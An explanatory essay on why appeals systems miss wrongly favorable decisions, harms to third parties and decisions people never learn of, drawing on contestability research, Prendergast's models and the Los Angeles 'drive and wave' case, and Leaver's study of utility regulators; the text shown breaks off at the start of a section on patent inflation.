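# Errors no one appeals: wrongly favorable decisions, harm to third parties, and people unaware of a decision

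## Which errors an appeal can find

An appeal is a request, by someone entitled to make it, to review a decision and change it. Courts, benefit offices, tax authorities, immigration services, banks and social media platforms all hear appeals. The office that made the decision may review it again, or the case may go to a tribunal, an ombudsman or a judge. As software has taken over decisions in lending, hiring and welfare, the right to appeal has been extended to those decisions. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people contest certain fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects on them. Australia's AI ethics framework of 2019 includes "contestability" among its eight principles. A decision system is contestable if the people it affects can challenge its decisions and have them changed.

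Appeals correct mistakes, but counting appeals misses many wrong decisions. An appeal starts only when someone is harmed by a decision, knows about it, disagrees with it and files. Someone who gets a benefit without qualifying for it is better off. A mistaken patent burdens companies that took no part in the application. A job-seeker rejected by a screening program may not know that any program looked at her file. Unappealed errors are wrong decisions that no one challenges, because everyone entitled to appeal either does not know about them, is not harmed by them or chooses not to file.

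### Right and wrong grants and denials

A system that grants or denies applications can make two kinds of error. *How Much of What Quality?* (Mashaw, 1980), a comment on the US disability benefits program, uses statistical terms for them, calling an erroneous denial a false negative and an erroneous grant a false positive. In plainer terms, a wrongful denial is a refusal or penalty given to someone who should not have received it under the rules. A wrongly favorable decision is a grant, approval or release given to someone who should not have received it under the rules. The subject of a decision is the person or organization it is about, and a third party is anyone else it affects.

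| Decision | Who loses by it | Who can be expected to appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Right grant | No one with a claim under the rules | No one |
| Right denial | The subject, as the rules require | Some subjects, who ought to lose |
| Wrongful denial | The subject | The subject, if aware, in disagreement and willing to file |
| Wrongly favorable decision | Whoever pays for the benefit or competes for it | No one, as a rule |
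| Decision that harms a third party | Someone outside the case | The third party, but only if aware of it and entitled to challenge it |
| Decision the subject never learns of | The subject, if the answer was no | No one |

The last two rows overlap with the first four. A mistaken patent is both a wrongly favorable decision and a harm to third parties, and an unannounced denial may also be wrongful. They have separate rows because the reason no one appeals is different. The recipient of a mistaken grant has no complaint, whereas the third party may have a strong one but lack standing, the legal right to bring a challenge.

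"Wrong" in the table means contrary to the rules, not that the decision turned out badly. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) draws this distinction using the example of a bank that wants to lend to people who will repay. The bank cannot observe that in advance, so it estimates each applicant's probability of repaying and lends to everyone above a threshold. A decision is "normatively correct" if it matches what the borrower actually does, and "epistemically correct" if it matches what the borrower's true details warranted at that threshold. If every approved borrower had a 95% chance of repaying and the threshold was 90%, one loan in twenty would still go bad even though the bank had followed its rules. A default is therefore weak evidence of a wrongly favorable decision. Better evidence is that the applicant never met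 the threshold, for instance because the file overstated her income.

Wrongly favorable decisions harm different people in different programs. Ho, Marcus and Ray (2021), in *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication*, a draft report to a US government advisory body, write that an agency that wrongly denies claims harms people who are often vulnerable, while one that wrongly grants them drains public funds and weakens confidence in the program. In a benefits program, the loss is spread across so many taxpayers that no individual feels it, but the harm from a wrongly granted patent can fall on a single firm. Masur (2011), in *Patent Inflation*, notes that a disability claimant who wins acquires no rights against other private parties, whereas a patent holder can assert the patent against companies that had no part in the proceedings.

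When a hospital allocates a scarce resource such as an organ, a ventilator or a bed, giving it to one patient by mistake means denying it to another. The second patient has good reason to object, but she would first have to know that someone was wrongly placed ahead of her.

### The chain behind a corrected denial

Even a wrongful denial, the error best suited to appeal, survives more often than one might expect. Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, analyzed 65 submissions that companies, universities, public bodies and individuals sent to the Australian government about its ethics framework, and drew from them the steps a challenge must pass through. Someone makes a decision. The person it concerns has to learn of it, and learn that a challenge is possible. She needs some account of the decision in order to judge whether it was wrong. She needs a route by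 which to file, and then somebody has to review the case. Written as a product, the steps after the decision give the chance that an appeal corrects a given wrongful denial:

**chance of correction = aware × disagrees × files × overturned**

Each factor is a share of the people who passed the previous step. For example, "Files" is the share of people who appeal among those who know of the decision and think it is wrong.

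Suppose an agency wrongly denies 4,000 people. Of these, 3,200 (80%) learn of the decision, 2,000 of those (62.5%) think it is wrong, 1,000 of those (50%) appeal, and 800 of those (80%) win. Appeals then correct 20% of the wrongful denials and leave 80% in place, even though no step loses more than half of the people who reach it.

The figures are invented, but each kind of loss occurs in practice. People do not learn of a decision when an agency sends no notice. Lyons and colleagues cite findings by the AI Now Institute, a research group, that US states using automated systems have failed to tell people about decisions or how to appeal them.

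People may also fail to dispute a wrong decision because they have no means of seeing the error. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, imagine a mortgage applicant, Aisha, whom a bank refuses because its records wrongly show too high a ratio of debt to income. If the bank happens to tell her which ratio would have got her approved, she can compare it with her own and discover the mistake. If it mentions some other factor instead, she may well accept the refusal. Some errors can't be seen in any single case. Cohen, Babic and colleagues (2023), in *How AI can learn from the law*, point to a hospital algorithm that used the cost of patients' past care as a stand-in for their medical need, and so recommended fewer resources for Black patients than for others equally in need. Researchers found the pattern only when they looked at many cases together.

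Filing an appeal takes money, time and stamina. Australia's "robo-debt" scheme matched welfare payments against tax returns and sent out debt notices automatically, leaving recipients to prove that they owed nothing. They could go to a tribunal, which did overturn debts, but Lyons and colleagues recount that many people never contested their notices and the scheme continued for about four years. The government conceded that the system was unlawful only after a class action. Ho and colleagues report that whether an immigrant is detained affects how likely that person is to appeal, however flawed the order.

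A person who receives a wrongly favorable decision probably knows about it and may even suspect a mistake. But she has nothing to gain by filing, so the third factor in the formula is close to zero, and so is the product. *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what explanations the GDPR requires, allows that people who receive a positive decision might find the exercise of their rights "redundant", though some may still want to verify that the decision was lawful and accurate. Such people exist, and anyone who expects the agency to reclaim the money later has a selfish reason to speak up early, but a correction system can't depend on either group.

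### Two agencies with the same appeals record

Suppose two agencies, A and B, each decide 100,000 applications, granting 60,000 and denying 40,000. At each agency, 4,000 of the denials are wrong. By the chain above, people appeal 1,000 of these and win 800. The other 36,000 denials are right, but people appeal 5% of them too, and lose all 1,800 appeals. Each agency then has 2,800 appeals and 800 reversals, so its reversal rate, the share of appealed decisions that change on appeal, is 29%.

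The agencies differ only in their grants. A made 600 wrong ones and B made 6,000.

| | Agency A | Agency B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful denials | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Wrong grants | 600 | 6,000 |
| All errors | 4,600 | 10,000 |
| Appeals | 2,800 | 2,800 |
| Reversals | 800 | 800 |
| Reversal rate | 29% | 29% |
| Share of all errors corrected | 17% | 8% |

B makes more than twice as many errors as A, but studying the two agencies' appeals records would not reveal this. Even if every wrongly denied person at both agencies knew of the decision, disagreed with it, appealed and won, appeals would correct 87% of A's errors and 40% of B's, and B's 6,000 wrong grants would remain. To detect the difference between the agencies, someone has to draw a sample of the grants and decide them again.

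The 29% reversal rate is a poor guide even to errors among the denials, because it depends heavily on how many people with weak cases appeal. If 10% of the rightly denied appealed instead of 5%, the rate would fall to 17%, and if only 1% did, it would rise to 59%, although the agency's decisions would be the same. The rate can also stay the same while fewer errors are corrected. If the agency's letters became so obscure that only half as many of both the rightly and the wrongly denied understood that they could appeal, reversals would drop from 800 to 400 and appeals from 2,800 to 1,400. The reversal rate would still be 29%, but half as many people would have their denials overturned.

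The example also assumes that reviewers never err in the appellant's favor. If 10% of the 1,800 weak appeals succeeded, they would add 180 wrong grants, which nobody would then appeal. The reversal rate would rise to 35%, making it look as though appeals were catching more mistakes.

Published reversal rates need the same caution. Mashaw reported in 1980 that courts reversed or sent back nearly half of the disability denials that claimants appealed to federal district courts. For direct appeals from the Patent and Trademark Office to the US Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, Masur puts the reversal rate from 1982 on at about 15%. These rates don't show that the patent office decided more accurately than the disability program, because the courts, the kinds of applicant and the reasons for bringing a case all differed. Mashaw's figure also doesn't show that half of all disability denials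 were wrong, since it covers only those that claimants appealed. If the reviewers were right, a count of reversals gives only a minimum number of errors, so 800 reversals mean at least 800 wrongful denials.

The Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), which advises federal agencies on procedure, gives a version of this warning in its official guidance, *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (2021). It tells agencies not to judge the quality of their work by appeal outcomes alone, since the cases that people appeal "may not be representative" of the whole caseload. The problem is greater for wrong grants, because in a system like A's or B's the appealed cases include none of them.

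Cohen and colleagues propose that software make the initial decision and that a human review it only on appeal. They have good reasons: expert time is scarce, people who appeal bring facts that the software lacked, and having a human check every case can make decisions worse. At agency A or B, though, human reviewers would see only 2,800 of 100,000 cases, all of them denials. Cohen and colleagues also discuss fees and penalties to discourage frivolous appeals, and free "appeal assistants" for people who would struggle to file. Both measures affect the third factor in the chain, but neither gives the recipient of a mistaken grant a reason to file.

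This does not mean that a wrong grant is as bad as a wrongful denial. Mashaw argued that errors matter more the further the claimant is from the legal standard, so a mistake about a borderline applicant is much less serious than one about somebody plainly disabled or plainly fit. He also found nothing in the disability program's statute or regulations that convincingly established which kind of error officials should prefer in doubtful cases. B's extra 5,400 errors might be mostly borderline or mostly flagrant, and the appeals record also cannot show which.

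### How definitions of contestability build in the limit

Designers of appeals processes for automated systems will probably start with the literature on contestability, much of which focuses on applicants who were turned down. Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a subject can use as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked, and they call it "relevant when an individual decision-subject receives an unfavorable decision". The subject has to detect the error. Huang and Grote's paper is about counterfactual explanations, such as "the bank would have approved the loan if your income were $5,000 higher". Considering only unfavorable decisions makes sense there, because people who are approved don't usually ask what would have led to a rejection.

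Lyons and colleagues deliberately kept the scope of contestability narrow. They put questions about whether a model is reliable across everyone it judges under a separate heading, "justification", which requires developers and authorities to validate, audit and monitor the model. Wrongly favorable decisions therefore belong under justification. The danger is that an organization could build an appeals process, call the system contestable and never do the auditing. Lyons and colleagues cite a report by the AI Now Institute that governments have done something similar, pointing to the existence of appeals to resist oversight.

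Freiesleben and colleagues' definition of a normatively contestable decision covers errors in both directions. A bank's decision is contestable if it refuses a loan to someone who would have repaid or grants one to someone who will default. Yet the paper opens with the question of how individuals can respond to negative decisions, and it recommends evidence for the individual to obtain and present.

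The usefulness of one kind of that evidence depends on who uses it. Often a bank could have trained many models that fit its data equally well but give different answers for particular people. Suppose that 70 out of 100 such models would approve a certain applicant and 30 would refuse her. Whichever answer is right, at least 30 of the models are wrong about her, so a model picked from the set has at least a 30% chance of being wrong. This calculation assumes that her details are accurate and that the bank has no good reason to trust its chosen model over the others. It works the same way whether the bank approved or refused her. Freiesleben and colleagues want banks to report the figure to the individual. An approved applicant has no use for it, but the bank could compute it for every loan it grants, without waiting for a complaint.

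Other writers would let more people object. Aler Tubella, Theodorou and colleagues (2020), in *Contestable Black Boxes*, describe a right to contest decisions with consequences for "individuals or the society". Their running example is Lufthansa's automated pricing, which raised fares by up to 30% just after its competitor Air Berlin went bankrupt. Consumers complained, and Germany's competition authority investigated and cleared the airline. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) describes contestation as "a credible second look" and asks whether "a person affected" by a decision can see how to challenge it. Cohen and colleagues would let a relative, a doctor, an insurer or anyone the decision affects bring the appeal.

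The Australian submissions leave the matter open. Some submitters wanted class actions, or a right for government bodies, lawyers and other groups to contest a decision on a person's behalf. The information commissioner of the state of Victoria suggested including people whom an algorithm might affect in the future. In the government's own document, the principle calls for a process whenever an algorithm "impacts a person", but the accompanying list of tools describes avenues for appeal when it "negatively affects a member of the public". The tools for putting the principle into practice are therefore narrower in scope than the principle itself seems to be.

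These definitions differ in which outcomes can be appealed and who may file. Extending appeals from "unfavorable" to "incorrect" outcomes changes little in practice, because people who receive wrongly favorable decisions do not want to appeal them. Allowing "anyone affected" to file, rather than only "the subject", can help find more errors, since a rival company or the next patient on the list has a motive to appeal. But those people are the least likely to hear of the decision, and outside the academic literature they often have no standing.

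### When two opponents face the decider

The argument so far holds for systems in which one party makes a request and an authority decides it. It holds weakly or not at all when two opposed parties are before the decider, because a decision that wrongly favors one side wrongs the other, who can appeal. If a court wrongly finds for the plaintiff, for example, the defendant knows of the error and can challenge it.

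Masur observes that in nearly every type of civil litigation or administrative proceeding, whichever side loses can appeal. He treats systems where only one side can appeal as exceptions and lists the important ones: disability and other federal benefits, immigration, tax, and jury verdicts in criminal cases, where the prosecution cannot appeal an acquittal. Patents belong with them, because when the patent office grants one "there is no losing party to appeal". These exceptions may cover few types of legal procedure, but they include a very large number of decisions. The Social Security Administration's judges alone disposed of more than 750,000 cases in 2018, according to Ho and colleagues. Decisions by a bank on a loan, by an employer's software on a job application or by a platform on a post are usually one-sided in the same way.

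Masur notes that a milder form of the asymmetry returns in two-sided proceedings if one kind of litigant appeals more often than the other, as tort defendants perhaps do compared with plaintiffs. In terms of the chain, both sides are aware of the decision and the loser generally disagrees with it, but the side with more money has the higher value for "files". Having two parties in a proceeding also protects only those two. A ruling or settlement that suits both at the expense of a neighbor, a competitor or a future customer is as safe from appeal as a mistaken grant.

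## Testing whether complaints push decision-makers toward yes

Where only one side can appeal, mistakes in that side's favor go uncorrected. Appeals and complaints may also change how officials decide. An official who hears about her mistakes only from people she turned down can avoid complaints by turning down fewer people.

In *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, Prendergast (2003) used a small mathematical model to work out when an official would give in to that temptation and what her employer could do about it. He later looked for the effect among Los Angeles police officers, and another economist, Clare Leaver, looked for a similar one among electricity regulators.

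### An official, a client and a superior

In Prendergast's model, an official decides whether to give a client a benefit, such as a medical procedure, a visa or release without arrest. Half of all clients qualify. Each client knows whether he qualifies, but the official has to find out, and she reaches the right conclusion with probability q, which is higher if she works hard. Her superior knows nothing about a case until he investigates it, which costs money but always reveals the truth.

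The superior first announces how often he will investigate each kind of case. The official then studies the file and decides. The client complains or stays silent, and the superior investigates with the probability he announced. If he finds that the official was wrong, he reverses her decision and she faces a penalty, such as losing her job. Otherwise her decision stands.

In Prendergast's model, every client wants the benefit, including those who don't qualify, so clients who receive it don't complain. Clients who were rightly denied don't complain either, because complaining takes a little effort and an investigation would only confirm the denial. That leaves only the wrongly denied to complain. Real complaints are less reliable, but Prendergast left out nuisance complaints because he wanted to study complaints that do point to errors. The distortion he finds therefore doesn't depend on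 clients abusing the system.

Suppose the official concludes that a client does not qualify. If she denies him, she is probably right, but if she is wrong he will complain. If she grants the benefit anyway, she is probably wrong, but he will say nothing. She has reason to be honest only if the denial is no more likely to bring her a penalty than the grant:

**(1 − q) × r(0,c) ≤ q × r(1,n)**

The probability that the superior investigates is r. The first item in the brackets is the decision (0 for a denial, 1 for a grant), and the second is the client's response (c for a complaint, n for none). So r(0,c) is the share of complaints about denials that the superior pursues, and r(1,n) is the share of grants without a complaint that he checks. On the left side, the official has misjudged the client with probability 1 − q, and the superior finds out with probability r(0,c). On the right side, she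 has judged the client correctly with probability q, which makes the grant a mistake, and the superior finds out with probability r(1,n).

The size of the penalty does not appear in the condition because it multiplies both sides equally. Doubling it doubles the expected penalty for both an honest denial and a knowingly wrong grant.

In Prendergast's main example, correcting an error is worth 1 and investigating a share r of cases costs r²/2, so each increase in the rate costs more than the one before. The superior therefore does best to set r equal to the chance that an investigation will find an error. A complaint always means an error, so he should investigate every complaint. If the official decides honestly and is right 80% of the time (q = 0.8), one grant in five is wrong, so the superior should investigate 20% of grants.

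At those rates, an honest denial has a 0.2 × 1 = 0.20 chance of being penalized and a knowingly wrong grant has a 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16 chance, so the official grants. A more accurate official would also grant, since at q = 0.95 the chances are 0.05 and 0.0475. With these costs, the efficient rates of investigation keep an official honest only if she is infallible.

The official would approve all 1,000 clients, half of them wrongly, and her superior would receive no complaints.

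The superior can restore honesty by checking 25% of grants instead of 20%, which raises the risk of a knowingly wrong grant to 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Or he can pursue only 80% of complaints, which lowers the risk of an honest denial to 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Either way the two risks are equal, and the official no longer gains by giving in. (Checking grants very heavily could push officials toward wrongful denials instead.)

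Outside the model, many people with good grounds for complaint never complain, which weakens the pressure to say yes. At the two imaginary agencies in the previous section, only 25% of wrongly denied applicants filed an appeal. If the official expected complaints from only a quarter of the people she wrongly denied, an honest denial would carry a risk of 0.05, and checking 6.25% of grants would be enough to keep her honest. Clearer letters and free help for appellants correct more wrongful denials, but they also make an honest denial riskier for the official. An agency that introduces them without checking more of its grants may push its staff toward saying yes.

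### Why a superior might ignore valid complaints

Checking more grants costs money, and ignoring complaints leaves errors in place. Prendergast shows that the best way to keep the official honest is to check some more grants and ignore some complaints. At q = 0.8, the superior pursues about 95% of complaints and checks about 24% of grants. The table shows the results of his formulas for three levels of accuracy. In each cell, the first figure is the efficient result if officials were honest regardless of their incentives, and the second is the result when the superior has to keep them honest.

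| Official's accuracy (q) | Complaints pursued | Grants checked | Errors corrected | Clients who end up with the benefit, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 100% → 79% | 40% → 53% | 70% → 66% | 620 → 553 |
| 0.8 | 100% → 95% | 20% → 24% | 60% → 59.5% | 580 → 571 |
| 0.9 | 100% → 99% | 10% → 11% | 55% → 54.9% | 545 → 544 |

Clients as a group do worse. In the first row, 67 fewer clients per 1,000 end up with the benefit. About 42 of them qualified and complained, but the superior ignored their complaints. The other 25 or so did not qualify, and lost the benefit because he checked more grants. He also investigates slightly more cases in total than efficient oversight would require, but corrects fewer errors.

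The first figure in each cell is an ideal that the superior cannot achieve, because the official would approve everyone if the superior investigated at the efficient rates.

The superior ignores the most complaints when the official is least accurate. An official who is often wrong has more to fear from an honest denial, so she needs more reassurance to give one. Prendergast finds that an agency may also make officials spend longer on each case than it warrants, because an official who is surer of her facts is less afraid to say no. Finally, the superior can abolish the penalty, which removes the official's reason to lie but also her reason to work hard.

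Slow offices that brush off complaints are common, and the model gives a reason why a sensibly run agency might behave this way. But indifference and small budgets can also cause this behavior. A manager who defends ignoring complaints on Prendergast's grounds should be able to show that the office also does the extra checks on grants that the policy requires, and the defense fails if the office checks no grants at all.

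Prendergast also explains that such agencies exist because people can't be trusted to claim only what they qualify for. Agencies decide the cases where clients want the benefit whether or not they qualify, and in those cases clients keep quiet about mistakes in their favor. He therefore thinks it unfair to compare a police department's handling of complaints with a department store's.

Prendergast does not extend the model to cases with two opposed parties, such as a suspect and a victim who can both complain, because the officer then risks a complaint either way. The model also assumes that officials want to avoid investigations. Prendergast argues that they would want to avoid them even if being proved right helped their careers as much as being proved wrong hurt them. Complaints lead investigators to errors, so investigations bring officials bad news on average.

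### What happened when Los Angeles changed its complaint handling

A police officer can avoid a suspect's complaint by leaving the suspect alone. *Drive and Wave* (Prendergast, 2021) studies what officers in Los Angeles did when their department began to take complaints much more seriously and then, less than five years later, largely stopped.

The first change followed the Rampart scandal, in which members of an anti-gang squad turned out to have committed crimes including a bank robbery and the theft of cocaine from an evidence room. In 1998 the department began sending every complaint against an officer to its Internal Affairs Division, which opened an investigation or, in less serious cases, returned the matter to the officer's commander. Complaints rose from 2,712 in 1997 to 6,965 in 1998. The department removed 60 officers in 1998, up from an average of 13 a year between 1992 and 1997.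 A complaint could also hurt a blameless officer, because the department would not promote or transfer anyone with an open case, and the average investigation in 1999 took almost nine months.

By 2002 the department had fallen behind on complaints. In November the monitor of its reform agreement with the US Department of Justice warned that the backlog threatened the whole agreement. Five days later the department announced that commanding officers could classify a complaint as "non-disciplinary", meaning it would lead to no punishment. The department did not publicize the change. It upheld 3,256 complaints in the first half of 2002, 1,325 in the first half of 2003 and 916 in the first half of 2006, although officers still received more than 5,000 complaints a year.

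Arrests per recorded crime moved with both changes, falling by 40% between 1998 and 2002 and returning to their 1998 level by 2006. Officers drove past in their patrol cars instead of stopping to deal with people, which they called "drive and wave." In a 2003 survey, over 90% agreed that the threat of complaints kept officers from being proactive on the street.

The Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department, which polices nearby communities with a similar population, did not change its oversight. Its arrests per crime varied by no more than 4% after 1998. Nine of the sheriff's stations are surrounded by areas that the city police patrol, so a shift in local crime should have affected them too, but their arrest rates also barely changed. The FBI and the California Highway Patrol did not make fewer arrests inside the city either.

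The 40% figure covers all offenses and is not statistically adjusted. For serious crimes the fall was 29%, and only about half of it had reversed by 2006. Prendergast also compared individual police stations with sheriff's stations, allowing for differences between crimes and between years, and estimated that arrests per serious crime fell by between an eighth and a quarter. The estimate depends on how he weights the crimes and which sheriff's stations he includes.

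Most of the fall came in 2000, two years after the new policy. Prendergast attributes the delay to slow investigations, since officers had to see what happened to their colleagues before they knew how much a complaint could hurt them. That is plausible, but the delay makes the timing of the fall weaker evidence that the policy caused it.

The scandal could also have changed how the police and the public behaved. Devi and Fryer (2020), in *Policing the Police*, found that when state or federal authorities investigated a police department, crime fell on average unless a "viral" incident of deadly force had come first, in which case homicides and total crime rose. The 2002 change in Los Angeles is a better test in this respect, because no new scandal prompted it and the public did not know about it. But William Bratton had become chief a month earlier. If he wanted more stops and arrests, he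 might have got them even under the old complaint rules, so he may be responsible for part of the recovery.

Prendergast also examined whether crime rose when arrests fell. Homicides in the city police's territory increased by 49% from 1998 to 2002, while those in the sheriff's territory did not change. By 2006 the city's homicides had fallen by 35%, while the sheriff's had risen slightly. He focused on homicide because its arrest rate fell the most, from 1.08 arrests per killing to 0.67. (One killing can lead to several arrests.) For most other crimes the chance of arrest changed by only about five percentage points, and he doubts that criminals would have noticed.

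Prendergast concludes that the oversight changes affected homicides, but cautions that before 1998 homicides had been falling faster in the city police's territory than in the sheriff's. Homicides also rose by 17% in a group of neighboring cities between 1998 and 2002, which suggests that about a third of the city's increase might have happened anyway. Only 11 of the 18 police stations recorded more homicides after the first change, whereas 17 made fewer arrests per crime. Prendergast draws no conclusion about the effect on crime as a whole. The evidence that officers made fewer arrests is much stronger than the evidence that people died as a result.

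### Whether the lost arrests were worth making

Prendergast thinks that officers withdrew because suspects' complaints came to matter much more than victims' complaints. In his 2021 model, an officer chooses whether to engage with a suspect and, if so, whether to use excessive force. Taking suspects' complaints more seriously discourages force, but it also discourages engaging, because an encounter can get out of hand even when the officer meant to behave, and investigators can make mistakes. Under moderate pressure, officers will engage without force if they have something to fear from victims they neglect, but may otherwise drive on.

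Victims in Los Angeles did have less influence. Only about 20% of serious crimes led to an arrest, so the victim of an unsolved burglary could not easily tell whether the officer had tried. Of 71 neglect-of-duty complaints the department upheld in the first quarter of 2005, only nine were about failing to investigate a crime properly. Most of the others were about lapses in procedure, such as failing to put a seat belt on a passenger. These figures date from after arrests fell because the department did not publish such detail earlier.

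If victims' complaints had kept officers from neglecting their work, arrests should have fallen further for drug offenses, which have no victim to complain, than for other crimes. Between 1998 and 2002, drug arrests fell by 40% and other arrests by 34%, but the station-level figures show no clear difference. Prendergast infers that victims had little influence over any kind of arrest. He may be right, but the comparison doesn't rule out low morale, which would also have reduced arrests of every kind.

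Some of the lost arrests may have been bad ones. More than 100 convictions were overturned after the Rampart scandal, so the 1998 arrest rate is a poor standard for good policing. After the department relaxed its oversight, arrests rose again, and recorded uses of non-lethal force rose from 1,653 in 2002 to 2,139 in 2003. Prendergast accepts that a fall in arrests can be an improvement if officers had been making some of them by excessive force, and he declines to call the changes inefficient overall. But he notes that arrests for violent crime fell about as much as arrests for lesser offenses, which is evidence against the idea that officers gave up only bad or trivial arrests. He counts arrests, not charges or convictions, so he cannot tell how many of the lost arrests would have held up in court.

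A study of Chicago comes closer to answering that. In March 2014 an Illinois court ruled that records of complaints against police officers were public. Ba, Rim and Rivera (2024), in *The Relationship between Officer Misconduct and Conviction-less Arrests*, compared arrests before and after the ruling. Among officers with no complaints the previous year, the chance of making an arrest on a given shift fell by about 9%. The share of their arrests that ended without charges fell by one percentage point, and the share of "not guilty" verdicts fell by 2.3 points, both from 20%. The arrests these officers stopped making seem to have been weaker than average.

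By contrast, the ruling itself did not change how often officers with three or more complaints made arrests. After the police union warned its members about the ruling that August, these officers appear to have made fewer arrests, but the share that ended without charges did not clearly fall. Ba and colleagues had no comparison group, so other events in Chicago in 2014 may account for some of the pattern. If the pattern is real, exposure to complaints made careful officers more selective and may have made those with the most complaints pull back from making arrests.

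In other research on the police, more scrutiny did not always reduce enforcement. Jordan and Kim (2025), in *Strengthening police oversight*, studied Chicago, where complaints were assigned almost at random to supervising investigators, some of whom opened investigations much more readily than others. They found that before a scandal hit the department, officers whose complaints went to the supervisors who opened investigations more readily made more arrests afterward. After the scandal, the effect reversed. Newman (2023), in *Complaints about police misconduct have adverse effects for Black civilians*, reports that police stops in New York eased after complaints by White civilians but intensified after complaints by Black civilians.

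Los Angeles probably stood out because its complaint system was so severe. A complaint there meant an automatic investigation, months without hope of promotion and a real chance of dismissal. Where a complaint has only minor consequences for an official, there is no reason to expect a retreat on the same scale.

### Regulators who fear criticism

Officials may give in even when no superior threatens to punish them. Leaver (2009) studied US regulators who may fear for their reputations. The paper's title, *Bureaucratic Minimal Squawk Behavior*, refers to officials choosing whatever will provoke the least public protest.

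In each state, a public utility commission controls what private electricity companies may charge. It allows a company enough revenue to cover its operating costs and earn a fair return on its assets. A company has good reason to ask for a rate review when its costs rise, but it keeps quiet when they fall, so the commission has to start a review itself to lower rates. Doing nothing is then a wrongly favorable decision that customers pay for, though few of them will know that the company's costs have fallen.

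In Leaver's model, the company knows its true costs, while the regulator has only an estimate. Some regulators are better at estimating than others, and each knows how good she is. The company lets it be known that it will publicize the mistake if a regulator wrongly cuts its rates, but will say nothing if she wrongly leaves them alone. Able regulators are happy to be judged on their rate cuts, but less able ones expect that cutting rates will reveal their lower ability to colleagues and future employers. They therefore sometimes leave rates alone even when they believe that costs have fallen. As in Prendergast's model, the officials least confident in their own judgment are the most likely to give in.

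Leaver tested this by looking at how long commissioners serve. A commissioner with a short term will soon need another job, so she should care more about her reputation. If fear of criticism is the problem, longer terms should produce more rate reviews when costs are falling. Under the theory of regulatory capture, in which companies in effect buy their regulators, longer terms should produce fewer reviews, because corrupt deals depend on trust, which takes time to build.

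The test in Leaver's 2007 version of the paper uses data on whether each of 99 electricity companies in 39 states faced a new rate review in each year from 1982 to 1990. Lengthening terms from five years to six was associated with a 12-percentage-point increase in the probability of a review for companies whose costs had fallen most, and no increase for companies whose costs had risen most. The average increase across all companies was about six points.

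Five states changed their terms during the period, mostly by shortening them. Pennsylvania, for example, cut its terms from ten years to five in 1986. In these five states, the share of companies facing a review dropped from 64% in 1982 to 5% in 1990. In states that kept long terms, it dropped from 57% to 24%. The drop was larger in the states that changed their terms, as Leaver expected, but with so few states the difference is only weakly significant.

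Longer terms also went with lower household bills, by about 0.067 cents per kilowatt-hour for each additional year, or roughly $7 a year for a home that uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours. The data did not consistently record whether the company or the commission had asked for a review, but if the extra reviews had mostly been companies seeking higher rates, bills should have gone up.

Leaver rejects the version of capture theory in which bribery gets easier the longer a regulator stays, because longer terms never reduced the number of reviews. That finding doesn't rule out an older version, in which regulators go easy on companies in the hope of being hired by them. Like her own theory, the older version predicts more leniency from commissioners on short terms. She sets it aside because laws had by then largely blocked moves from a commission to the industry. She also allows that companies may have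 been able to both bribe and criticize, and chose criticism because it was cheaper.

Experience is another possible explanation, since commissioners who stay longer learn how to run a review. Leaver replies that the number of reviews fell as soon as states shortened terms, before commissioners could have lost any experience. This is a good argument against experience as the whole explanation. Her evidence for the fear of criticism is still indirect. She finds that job security and toughness went together, as one would expect if regulators feared criticism, but she never observes a company criticizing a regulator or threatening to.

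### Signs to look for

A manager can estimate the pressure on her officials to grant from three figures: the share of wrongly denied people who complain, the share of complaints that the office investigates, and the share of grants that it checks. Suppose a quarter of wrongly denied people complain, the office investigates every complaint, and it checks 1% of grants. If both kinds of error carry the same penalty, Prendergast's reasoning implies that an official is safer granting whenever she thinks the applicant has more than about a 4% chance of qualifying. If the office checks no grants, granting is always safer. Most officials care about more than avoiding penalties, so this threshold measures the pressure on them, not what they do.

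The manager can test the effect of complaints by comparing grant rates before and after a change in complaint handling, preferably alongside an office that made no change. Suppose an office that decides 100,000 applications a year starts investigating every complaint. Its grants rise from 60,000 to 65,000, while grants at a similar office stay level. The office then re-decides a random sample of grants from each year and finds that 5% of the earlier ones and 8% of the later ones were wrong. The change therefore produced 2,200 more wrong grants (up from 3,000 to 5,200), but also 2,800 more right ones (up from 57,000 to 59,800), presumably to people the office would previously have turned away. The grant rate alone would not have shown that most of the additional grants were right.

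Experience in Los Angeles suggests waiting at least two years before concluding that nothing has happened. A fall in grants after the office later relaxes its complaint handling would considerably strengthen the case that complaints push decision-makers toward yes. Several other comparisons can help, but the manager would need to rule out an innocent explanation for each.

| Comparison | Sign of pressure toward yes | Innocent explanation |
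|---|---|---|
| An official's decisions before and after a complaint against her | She grants more borderline applications afterward | She was too strict and has learned from it |
| Similar applications from people more and less likely to complain, such as those with and without a lawyer | The likely complainers get more grants | Lawyers supply better evidence |
| Less and more confident officials handling similar files | The less confident ones grant more | They have more sympathy for applicants |
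| Work that officials can choose not to start, such as inspections, rate reviews or street stops | They start less of it when complaints become more costly to them | They have dropped work that was not worth doing |

The last comparison matters most where a favorable decision leaves no record. If an officer drives past a suspect, there is no file to sample, and the only trace of the decision is a fall in the number of cases.

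## Testing whether appeals loosen the rules themselves

An official who is inclined to approve applications applies a rule loosely in case after case but doesn't change the rule itself. Appeals can change it, because a court's decision may set a precedent that the office must follow in later cases. If only refused applicants can appeal, the court hears mostly from people who want more than the office would give them, and its precedents may gradually loosen the rule.

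Masur argues that this happened to US patent law, and calls the result patent inflation. Two other legal scholars checked his argument against the court's decisions, and both doubted it, for nearly opposite reasons.

### How the line moves

All possible inventions could be arranged in a row, from plainly patentable on the left to plainly unpatentable on the right. The Federal Circuit draws a line somewhere along that row through its precedents. The patent office is supposed to grant patents for inventions to the left of that line and refuse the rest.

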